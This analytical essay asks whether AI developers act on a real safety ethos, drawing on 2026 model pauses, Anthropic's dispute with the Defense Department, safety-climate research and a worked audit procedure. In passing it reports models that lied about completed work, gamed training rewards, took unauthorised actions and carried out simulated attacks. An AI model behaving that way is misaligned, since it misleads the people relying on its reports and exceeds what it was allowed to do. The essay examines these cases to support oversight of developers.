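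Jain also said that safety always involves a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by shelving the model.

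Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a separate decision from the September pause, because OpenAI says a different model caused the incident behind the pause. If OpenAI had wanted only to calm the public, it could have paused training and still launched Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

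But OpenAI already had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Suppose customers would have spent $1 billion on GPT-6.1 Astra, but will now spend $900 million of that on OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI then loses $100 million in sales, but it may save some or all of that by avoiding lawsuits and cancelled contracts.

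An agent that lies about its work is also a bad product. If it reports checking 400 invoices when it checked only 40, the accountant using it will want a refund. A company with no interest in public safety could have rejected this model for poor quality alone. The news also came after months of scrutiny and the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when another misbehaving agent would have been especially embarrassing.

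Suppose 80% of companies with a safety ethos would shelve a model like this, and 40% of companies without one. The decision would then raise the observer's estimate that OpenAI has a safety ethos from 30% to about 46%. That is better evidence than the pauses, but far from proof. It would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had had no other new models to sell, or if the fault had endangered strangers without annoying customers.

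Releases are also hard to interpret. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to act as intended, and said it respected safety restrictions far more reliably than its predecessor. But Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If OpenAI knew of similar results before the launch and thought waiting would be safer, the release belongs in the table's last row. If it trusted its own tests, the release may only show that it was wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without records of what the company's leaders knew and discussed.

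### What Anthropic did before the scandal

The best candidates for a pause that nobody would have noticed come from Anthropic, in the months before its agents' unauthorised actions became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to find ways of earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments.

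Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that this began around the time Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking abilities.

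Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and no scandal had forced it to. Few outsiders would have known if it had skipped them, so the steps may seem to fit the table's 72% row.

But the table's 10% chance that an incentive-driven company would have taken the same steps is too low, because such a company also had good reasons to take them. A model that learns to cheat in training is worse at the work customers pay for. Anthropic also thought Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Customers value reliability and privacy too. If 60% of companies with the ethos and 40% of companies without it would have taken these steps, the observer's estimate would rise only to about 39%.

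Anthropic also chose when to mention these steps. It described them on 31 August in a post about incidents that had embarrassed it, where a company would naturally include facts that make it look careful. But it also admitted failures that it would have left out if it wanted only to look good. Its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed environments, which then stayed in training for longer, and its security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. These admissions make the account more credible, though they also show that leaders' good intentions don't always influence the person who has to decide whether a warning is a false alarm.

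These steps would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives if the company published the cases where it decided against a delay. For example, a list of every time a monitoring team asked to stop a training run last year, with the company's answer to each request, would be more useful than a description of the one run it partly repeated.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was over how the department could use the company's AI model, Claude, not over a dangerous new model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department but refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human control. The department threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let the department bar its contractors from using the company's products. *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*,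 a RealClearMarkets essay by the public affairs professor Ivan Sascha Sheehan, warned at the time that the designation could cost Anthropic far more than the contract.

Anthropic kept its restrictions. On 3 March 2026, the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic sued over both designations and got opposite results.

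In August, a federal judge in California threw out one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that she left the department free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, and that the company's public advocacy on AI safety was unconnected to it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

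The courts disagreed about what the government was punishing, but in both accounts Anthropic suffered for something it could have avoided by accepting the term, or at least by keeping quiet about its objections. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), but government contractors that relied on its models still faced legal risk.

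The $200 million contract was a small sacrifice. Sheehan writes that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and was worth $380 billion, so the contract equaled about 0.05% of its value. The threatened loss of other customers could have been much larger. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that loss, and Anthropic couldn't have known its size in advance. That uncertainty would have given a purely incentive-driven company a good reason to compromise.

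Profit could still explain some of the refusal. Customers who fear surveillance and researchers Anthropic wants to hire may both prefer a company that stood up to the Pentagon. Anthropic's engineers might have resigned if it had given in. If Claude had controlled a weapon that killed the wrong people, the company would have shared the blame. It might also have worried that if it gave in once, the government would dictate other terms later.

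Sheehan doubts Anthropic's motives more generally. He argues that its altruism and its strategic interest align too neatly, because the regulation it lobbies for would burden smaller competitors more. This is a fair reason to discount Anthropic's support for regulation. Strategic interest explains the dispute less well, because the company gave up a customer and gained no obvious protection from competitors.

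Anthropic also kept up its refusal. It was still fighting the designation in November, after losing in the appeals court, although most of the favourable publicity had probably come in the first weeks. Pride may explain some of this, since backing down after defying the government in public would be humiliating. But this case still distinguishes between motives better than any of the pauses, because a company interested only in money would quite likely have looked for a quiet compromise by then.

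But the dispute shows most clearly that Anthropic will defend limits on how people use its models. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would delay a dangerous model when a rival was about to overtake it. A developer could refuse on principle to help with surveillance and still rush its safety tests.

The ruling also changes how outsiders should judge other developers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the government may now treat a developer's restrictions on its models as a supply chain risk, even if the developer has no hostile intent. That raises *g*, the extra profit from the less safe option, for any developer negotiating a similar contract. Because developers now know the likely consequences of refusing such terms, a refusal would be stronger evidence that a company values safety, while acceptance reveals less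 about its values than it did when a company had little to lose by refusing.

### Can staff be sincere and still change nothing?

Many of Anthropic's employees and some of its senior leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. In its August post, Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate that pace as soon as possible.

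The letter is some evidence of a shared ethos. In Gilbert's terms, its signers have openly expressed a commitment in front of one another. If a director who signed it then opposes a workable agreement to slow down, an engineer who also signed is entitled to ask why.

But employees risked little by signing a letter that senior leaders had also signed, compared with one that criticised those leaders. The signatories also asked for a coordinated slowdown, which a leading company might want for commercial reasons, because slowing its rivals too could protect its lead. A request for Anthropic to stop alone would have been better evidence, especially if the company's leaders had opposed it.

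Some critics of AI developers accept that the staff are sincere but think this sincerity makes no difference. In their view, a developer funds safety research, employs thoughtful people and writes careful policies only as long as these don't interfere with the race to build more powerful models. When they do, the company finds a reason why going ahead is the responsible choice. Staff who accept the reason stay, and the others leave. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. It is a version of the problem Fricker saw at the BBC, where people's good values didn't explain what the institution did.

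To test this view, the observer has to split the companies without an effective ethos into two groups. Suppose the observer initially sees a 30% chance that a company's values affect its decisions, a 40% chance that its staff are sincere but ineffective, and a 30% chance that its staff don't care. Assume also that staff would sign a letter like this at 80% of companies in each of the first two groups and at 20% of those in the last.

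| | Values affect decisions | Sincere but ineffective | Staff don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| After the letter | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| After a costly hidden pause as well | 79% | 18% | 3% |

The letter mostly rules out the idea that nobody at the company cares. It does nothing to separate the first two possibilities, since sincere staff would sign whether or not anyone listened to them. The hidden pause separates them well, because it requires the company to act on its values when that is expensive. (As in the earlier example, 60% of companies with an effective ethos would make the pause and 10% of the others.)

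A critic who holds this view has to say in advance what would count against it. Otherwise the critic can explain away any outcome, dismissing small safety spending as cheap and large spending as good publicity. In early 2026, a critic could reasonably have predicted that Anthropic would give in to the Defense Department once the designation took effect, or quietly drop its restrictions later. By mid-November, it had apparently done neither, which counts against the claim that the staff's values never change an important decision.

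The critic can still make a narrower claim, that these values affect which customers a company accepts but not how fast it builds new models. Developers can often give up money more easily than time. Spending 5% of its computing power on safety research may barely affect the teams building a company's next model, while delaying every step of their work by 5% pushes back every launch and lets rivals get closer.

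On this narrower view, OpenAI's spending on monitoring proves little, but its pauses and its cancelled launch are stronger evidence because they slowed the company down. Anthropic's month-long freeze is also some evidence, though it covered only changes to training environments, which are one part of building a model. None of these delays lasted very long, and there is no clear sign that any of them made a company lose its place among the leading developers. The critic can therefore still say that the companies slow down only when doing so puts little at risk.

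The training delay that Amodei announced soon after Anthropic's stock market debut is a better test, because the company's new shareholders would bear part of the cost. But Amodei had spent the autumn urging the industry to slow down, and he would have looked foolish if his own company hadn't. The delay would count strongly against the critics if rivals kept training at full speed and Anthropic extended it when its safeguards weren't ready after six weeks.

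## Can safety culture be measured from inside?

Outsiders have had to judge the pauses of 2026 by their timing and their cost. An assessor with access to a company could also question its staff, sit in on meetings and read its records. Other industries have studied their safety cultures this way for decades, so an assessor of AI developers wouldn't have to invent the methods.

### What can an observer see?

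In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) divides culture into three levels, from most to least visible to an observer: things people can see and feel, stated beliefs and values, and unconscious assumptions. MIT Sloan summarises the middle level as the "reasons and/or rationalizations" for members' behaviour, so it can include the honest self-deception that worried Kant.

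Visible things are easy to record but hard to interpret. Kroll and colleagues mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", and see this as a sign of a culture that put growth ahead of problems with its products. A visitor might have taken the name as a joke. To tell which interpretation was right, the visitor would need to know what happened to people who brought bad news into the room.

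Suppose an AI developer holds a safety review before every launch (a visible practice) and its staff say that safety comes first (a stated value). But the staff also take for granted that the launch date is fixed and that the purpose of the review is to get the model ready by then. They learned this without being told, by noticing which suggestions their colleagues took seriously. If a questionnaire asks whether safety comes first, they will honestly answer yes.

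Inspections and documents mostly reveal practices, while questionnaires and interviews mostly reveal stated values. Schein doubted that questionnaires could reveal the underlying assumptions. He preferred to have an outsider ask a group of employees about mismatches between their practices and stated values. At this developer, the outsider might ask why no review has ever moved a launch date, and an awkward silence in response would be more informative than the questionnaire.

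The assumptions are also the level that matters most for the stability condition, because they determine which options people consider when safety becomes expensive.

### What a survey of the staff can show

The usual questionnaire measures safety climate, meaning the staff's shared impression of how much priority safety really gets at work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in a 1980 study of Israeli factories. Respondents rate their agreement with a series of statements, typically from 1 to 5. The statements on the left paraphrase common ones, and those on the right adapt them to an AI developer.

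| In a factory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard | Managers act quickly when a tester reports a dangerous capability |
| Managers consider safety when they set the pace of production | Managers consider testing time when they set a launch date |
| My supervisor insists on the safety rules when we fall behind | My team leader insists on every safety test when a launch is late |

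Researchers average the answers for each team, but they also check whether its members agree with one another. One common measure compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. If everyone in a team answers 4, the variance is zero and agreement is 1. If half the team answers 5 and the other half 3, the average is still 4, but the variance is 1 and agreement falls to 0.5. Researchers often want agreement of at least 0.7 before they treat a score as belonging to the team. Measuring agreement helps an assessor check whether a team shares an ethos.

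A company-wide average has the same flaw as the headcount at Sorrel, the imaginary developer with a caring staff and an indifferent board. If its 3,000 employees averaged 4.6 and its nine directors 1.5, the company would still score 4.59. An assessor should therefore report the directors' answers separately, although the directors may not answer honestly if they know a regulator will read their answers.

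Climate scores do have some connection with accidents. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues found that, of the factors they compared, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

But injuries can also lower the scores. Suppose two factories are equally careful and each averages two injuries a year. One year, by chance, one has five and the other has none. If researchers then survey both, workers at the factory with five injuries will probably say their managers neglect safety. The researchers will find that low scores go with high injury rates, even though the factories are equally careful.

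In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries before a safety survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted a workplace's survey scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. The longer the period over which researchers counted injuries, the less well the scores predicted them. The most dependable predictor was whether workers thought management was committed to safety. So the surveys have some predictive value, but they partly reflect recent injuries.

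This is a bigger problem for AI developers, which have had too few serious accidents to check the scores against. High scores might only mean that a developer has been lucky so far. After an incident like those of summer 2026, scores could fall while the company was spending more on security than ever.

A climate survey can give limited evidence on the stability condition. The statement about late launches describes a real conflict between safety and money, and a tester knows whether her team leader skips tests. But the conflicts she sees involve a few days' work, and she can't know what the board would do if a delay cost $500 million. She also may not know why her team leader insists on the tests. If an insurer demands them, she could truthfully give the company full marks for safety climate while its compliance was entirely incentive-driven.

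To learn more about motive, an assessor could ask staff what reason they would give if a colleague proposed skipping a test. If most staff independently say that somebody could get hurt, that is some evidence of a shared ethos, and stronger evidence if they weren't expecting the question.

### Three methods together at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine all five of its American refineries. BP formed and paid for the panel, and James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired it.

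This panel reported "material deficiencies" at all five refineries, although the company paid for the assessment and might have expected a favorable one. The *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. So an AI developer can pay for an assessment without undermining it, at least if a public body has asked for it and the assessors are prominent enough not to need more work from the developer.

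Rodriguez (2011) lists the panel's methods as interviews, refinery visits, a survey and a review of documents. Each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose that, according to a refinery's records, operators test every alarm monthly, but one operator tells an interviewer that he and his colleagues often sign the form without doing the test. He may be exaggerating or acting on a grudge, but a survey can show whether other operators say the same, and a visitor can ask to see the next test.

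The panel was interested in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks. Personal safety is about falls, cuts and similar injuries to workers. According to the conclusions quoted by Izundu, BP mistakenly took its reduced personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a fall in offensive answers from its chatbot as a sign that its models were safe, because that figure doesn't measure whether a model could break out of its test environment.

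According to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*, the panel found at every refinery that people tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks. But it described an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A single culture score for BP would have hidden that difference. An AI developer's cybersecurity testers and product teams could differ as much.

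Even with all this access, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) said it lacked enough information to determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City in more depth, did conclude that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had damaged safety there.

The BP review could therefore show that a safety culture was missing more easily than it could have shown that one was present. Workers routinely ignoring a dangerous fault is strong evidence that the company doesn't give safety its proper weight. If the panel had found no ignored faults, the reason might have been a genuine safety culture or pressure from strict insurers.

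Documents can reveal motive when they record how a company reacted to unwelcome news. Kroll and colleagues describe how a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department then changed the core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, bond losses set off a run, and the bank collapsed. A survey in the meantime might have found plenty of staff who said they took risk seriously, but the revised assumptions were much better evidence of how the bank handled a conflict between caution and growth.

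### When the programme and the work come apart

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them to. A company with an ethics board looks legitimate whether or not the board changes anything. To keep that approval without changing how it works, the organisation lets its practice diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

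Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, distinguish two ways a policy can fail. The first is that people don't follow it, as might happen when a headteacher announces a new teaching method but never checks whether anyone uses it. The second is that people follow it, but it does little for the goal. For example, an AI developer's testers could complete every test in its safety framework even though the tests can't detect the danger they were written for. An auditor who checks only whether the company follows its procedures would catch the first failure but not the second.

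Ali and colleagues looked for decoupling by interviewing 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and other events in 2022. Their interviewees dealt mainly with problems like unfair algorithms, not catastrophic risks, and the industry has changed a lot since then. The study is therefore best read as a historical account, although the pressures it describes persist.

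Most product teams were friendly to the ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but difficulties began when a recommendation threatened a launch. Managers decided how much time to spend on ethics, and their targets were usually revenue or the number of users. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

The same intern had worked at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team was supposed to show that the company would lose less money by slowing its platform down than by leaving it alone, and he never saw anyone find evidence strong enough to show this. In the terms used earlier, the team could succeed only by proving that *g* was negative. Another interviewee said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better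 product.

These accounts are relevant to the ethos condition. If people who care about harm have to describe it as a financial cost before anyone will act, their concern doesn't explain the company's decisions. One polite euphemism isn't enough to conclude this, since people also adapt their language to busy colleagues who share their values. The intern's story is stronger evidence, because the company refused to act on the harm alone.

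*Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging picture. The researchers interviewed 30 employees of five technology businesses in Britain between June 2021 and March 2022, including an internet provider, two large software companies and a small recruitment start-up. They distinguished espoused values, which a company displays on its website, from enacted values, which guide what people do.

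Most interviewees knew their company's values well and said that colleagues lived by them. One described a culture with "antibodies" against people who advance themselves at others' expense. Another said colleagues would drop their own work to help someone who was stuck. Only two were clearly sceptical. A founder called values "corporatey things", and a recent graduate said there was little beneath the surface.

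The contrast with the earlier study may come partly from how each team recruited its interviewees. Maile and colleagues first approached companies, through human resources staff or senior directors, and a company with a miserable culture had good reason to decline. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people individually, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who accepted mostly had jobs that brought them into conflict with product teams. These methods may have led Maile and colleagues to companies with unusually contented staff and Ali and colleagues to unusually frustrated employees.

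The values in the British study also rarely conflicted with profit, since teamwork and putting the customer first usually help a business make money. Some interviewees said that their values had never really conflicted with the company's, and one said that nobody had ever ordered them to ignore a concern. That is good news about those workplaces, but it leaves the stability condition untested. The study better supports the ethos condition, because colleagues seem to hold one another to the values in everyday conversation, as Fricker's account requires.

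An assessor interviewing an AI developer's staff could improve on both studies by choosing interviewees at random and asking each about particular decisions. "Tell me about the last time a safety concern delayed a launch" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Does your company value safety?"

### What the ratings of AI developers measure

No public rating of AI developers rests on this kind of access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company "has a strong risk culture". Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less.

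The scorers read only the companies' frameworks, so the scores don't measure how the companies behave. A company earned credit if it promised in its framework to build a strong risk culture, or mentioned things that contribute to one, such as training and safety drills. Meta and Amazon scored zero because their frameworks didn't mention the subject, and their staff could have been either careful or reckless. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and attention to risk in daily work.

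xAI's scores show how far a company's words and conduct can diverge. It got 50% for risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Combined with its scores for statements from the top and whistleblower protection, this gave xAI the second-highest culture score of the twelve, behind Anthropic. But the scorers also report that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

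Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them, and underrate careful companies that publish little. The risk-culture criterion also makes up less than 1% of a company's overall score. It can't address either condition by itself, but an assessor can use it to decide what to ask for next, such as the dates of NVIDIA's last three drills and what changed afterwards.

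Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed asking whether a company is likely to comply with its framework and whether the people who carry it out have the power to do so. They suggested audits with access to confidential information and key staff as one way to apply their rubric. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a preprint comparing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, argues that staff may lose the power to carry out a framework when their company is under competitive pressure. It describes how an ethics team can keep its title and its meetings while launches speed up and its objections stop affecting them. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes only from public documents and press reports, which mostly cover disputes that went badly.

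### Can staff report what they see?

Surveys and interviews depend on staff telling the truth, which they may not do if they fear for their jobs. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left a company because he expected to discover a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. AI developers have also restricted what former staff can say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

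Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks on whether staff could speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI got 75%. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but didn't promise to protect people who used it. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

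California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who made the report informed of progress. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so a designer who sees an alarming test result may not qualify. The European Union's general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees.

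The law requires developers to have a reporting channel, so having one is weak evidence about their motives. The number of reports is also ambiguous. If nobody at a company with 3,000 employees has used the channel in a year, perhaps nothing went wrong, perhaps people solved problems by talking to their managers, or perhaps they were afraid to report. An assessor could learn more by tracking what happened to each report. Suppose staff made 40 reports, 12 of which recommended an expensive delay, and the company delayed in 5 of those cases. The 12 are potential conflict cases, and the company's written replies may show what it weighed against the danger.

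Whistleblowers are especially useful for testing the stability condition because the company doesn't choose what they reveal. This partly solves the problem with announced pauses, which is that outsiders hear about the one time a company delayed and not the nine times it refused to. But people with complaints are more likely to come forward than people who watched a difficult decision go well, so their reports can make a company look worse than it is.

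### Can a company install a safety culture?

Once assessors start measuring culture, companies will want to know how to get a better score. In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues warned against treating safety culture as a component that a company can add. They drew on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noted that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. They think culture grows out of a company's history and who has power in it. Culture can make an action seem legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but people still have to take the action.

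The junior pilot's decision stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a loss now to avoid a catastrophe later. Kroll and colleagues stress that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't guarantee that the outcome will be avoided. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the cold made the rockets more likely to fail. Managers heard them, but the launch went ahead and all seven crew members died.

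A company might respond by appointing an official critic. Experiments with teams suggest that this does little if teammates think the critic is only playing a role. Kroll and colleagues add that a critic needs independence, information, protection and some influence over decisions. A developer that wanted a good rating could create the post, set up an anonymous hotline and run a climate survey within three months. An inspector would see all three, but a record of launches the critic had stopped would take longer to build.

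Measurement can still be useful despite this warning. Kroll and colleagues accept that some training helps teams to overcome hierarchy and to understand a situation in the same way, and a survey may reveal which teams need it. They also suggest that an assessor ask whether the company has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive, which is a sharper question than whether staff feel free to object. Suppose a developer's rules require a launch to stop if the head of testing objects, and allow only the full board to restart it, with written reasons. An assessor can look up every objection in the past two years, see how much money was at stake each time and read the board's reasons.

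## How could an independent assessor run the test?

An assessor can start by looking up a few stopped launches, but Fricker's two conditions also cover decisions that nobody recorded as safety decisions, and the reasons behind them. The seven steps below are a new, untested proposal based on the problems described so far.

1. Decide which promises and decisions count before learning how any of them turned out.
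2. Get a full log of conflict cases, including those that never became public.
3. Estimate what the safer option cost the company each time.
4. List every incentive that favoured the safer option, and subtract its value from the cost.
5. Read the records people made at the time, to learn what reasons they gave, who objected and what happened afterwards.
6. Compare decisions the company made under different amounts of pressure or observation.
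7. Report a range for how much the company would give up for safety, without a pass or a fail.

The costs and incentives matter mainly for the stability condition, and the records for the ethos condition.

### One decision, worked through

Linden, another imaginary developer, planned to launch a model in the second week of May. On 6 May, its testers found that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. They asked for a delay, and Linden launched ten weeks late. An assessor arrives the following January.

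Before opening any files, the assessor publishes a rule about what counts. The rule covers every request in the past two years by someone responsible for safety to delay, restrict or cancel something, if agreeing would have cost Linden more than $5 million. It also covers every promise in Linden's safety framework as it stood two years ago, including those Linden has since deleted. Otherwise, an assessor who admired the delay in May could choose criteria that included it but left out an embarrassing refusal.

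The rule applies to training and internal use as well as releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. An assessor who chose only the most visible decisions would make the same mistake.

Linden then hands over a log of 12 cases. The assessor also interviews randomly chosen staff, who between them describe 10 cases, 8 of which are in the log. If the log contains 8 of the 10 cases that staff remember, it probably contains about 80% of all cases, so the true total is about 15:

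estimated total = (cases in the log × cases from interviews) ÷ cases in both = (12 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15

Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The log and the interviews together contain 14 different cases, so perhaps one is still missing. But the formula assumes that a case missing from the log is as likely as any other to come up in an interview. If staff are afraid to mention Linden's worst refusal, it will be missing from both lists and the estimate will be too low.

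Computing records can help reveal a paused training run, because chip use drops even if nobody talks about the pause. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine how a developer uses its computing hardware. If the developer can't account for all of it, it may not understand its own activities, or it may be trying to mislead the auditor.

To estimate what the delay in May cost, the assessor starts with the $20 million a week that customers were expected to spend on the new model, or $200 million over ten weeks. Some of those customers bought it later. If 60% did, Linden lost $80 million in sales, and if 20% did, it lost $160 million. Building the safeguards cost another $20 million, so the safer option cost between $100 million and $180 million. Several people should make this estimate separately, discuss their differences and then revise their figures. Alaga and colleagues suggest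 this method, called a Delphi study, as a way to grade safety frameworks.

The assessor also has to check that the model was otherwise ready. If the chips needed to run it for customers didn't arrive until June, Linden gave up almost nothing during the first few weeks of the delay.

Linden also had reasons to wait that had nothing to do with concern for hospitals.

| Incentive to wait | Low estimate | High estimate |
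|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an expected fine | $15 million | $30 million |
| Avoiding expected lawsuits | $5 million | $15 million |
| Later business from cautious customers | $10 million | $25 million |
| Total | $30 million | $70 million |

Subtracting these from the cost gives a *g* of between $30 million (the lowest cost minus the highest incentives) and $150 million (the highest cost minus the lowest incentives). In its own memos, Linden estimated the cost at $130 million and the incentives at $40 million, which makes *g* $90 million. This figure is more useful than the range if the memos were written honestly. All these values of *g* are above zero, so the delay was a conflict case.

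The records from May help explain why Linden waited. Its directors met on 9 May. According to the minutes, the head of sales objected that a rival would launch in June, and a director asked how many hospitals used the vulnerable software. The lawyers didn't estimate the fine until 14 May, five days after the decision. The directors could still have worried about a fine, so the assessor asks each of them separately what they had expected.

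Linden had planned to wait eight weeks but waited two more after the safeguards failed a test. It adjusted the sales staff's targets so that nobody lost a bonus because of the delay. The tester who had reported the problem was running a larger team by autumn. This suggests that Linden based the length of the delay on the danger, and that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns.

The assessor next compares cases that outsiders would probably have noticed with cases they would probably have missed. The pollution monitors that ran every sixth day allowed a similar comparison.

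| | Requests for a safer option | Linden agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would probably have noticed | 8 | 6 |
| Outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed | 6 | 4 |

Linden agreed to 75% of the visible requests and 67% of the hidden ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also be unfair if the hidden requests had required much smaller sacrifices, so the assessor checks that the sacrifices were similar.

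Linden refused four requests, one of which concerned a danger as serious as the one in May. In that request, Linden's security team asked the company to stop using a powerful research model internally for six months. The assessor estimates that *g* was between $300 million and $500 million, and Linden's own figure was $400 million.

The assessor can now report that, for dangers of this kind, Linden's *V* was between $30 million and $500 million. Linden's own figures narrow that to between $90 million and $400 million. The range is wide, but a regulator can learn more from it than from a pass or a fail. If a similar model could be expected to do $600 million of harm to outsiders, Linden's concern for safety is too weak even at the top of the range. If the expected harm is $20 million, that concern is strong enough even at the bottom.

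### What would count against an ethos?

Linden's refusal to stop using the research model isn't conclusive, because stopping would have been such a large sacrifice. But refusing to spend $6 million to prevent the same danger would have counted heavily against Linden.

Behaving well mainly in public would also count against Linden. Suppose it had agreed to 6 of the 8 visible requests but only 1 of the 6 hidden ones. If visibility made no difference to its decisions, the chance of the agreements favouring visible requests this strongly would be only about 5%. The assessor should then suspect that Linden was mostly protecting its reputation.

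The records could also be evidence against an ethos, even if the delay looked the same. Suppose the directors had waited for the lawyers to estimate the fine before deciding, had then asked for the shortest delay that would satisfy a court, and had launched even though the safeguards failed their test in week eight. *g* would still have been positive if the lawyers had overlooked some of the costs, but nobody at Linden would have meant to give anything up for the hospitals.

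The assessor should also check which cases are missing from Linden's log. A company with 3,000 employees will lose track of some decisions by accident, so two random omissions are just poor record-keeping. But if both missing cases are expensive refusals, the assessor should widen the search and trust the rest of the log less.

### Who could get the access?

The procedure is useless without internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, each giving more confidence in the result than the one before. The last column below applies these levels to the seven steps.

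| Level | Length | Access to the company's decisions | Enough for the seven steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Written statements, an organisation chart and some private information about one system | No |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, release checklists, logs of concerns passed up to managers, and interviews in several departments | Mostly, if the company is honest |
| 3 | Years | Authority to examine any area of concern | Yes |
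| 4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Yes, even if the company tries to deceive the auditor |

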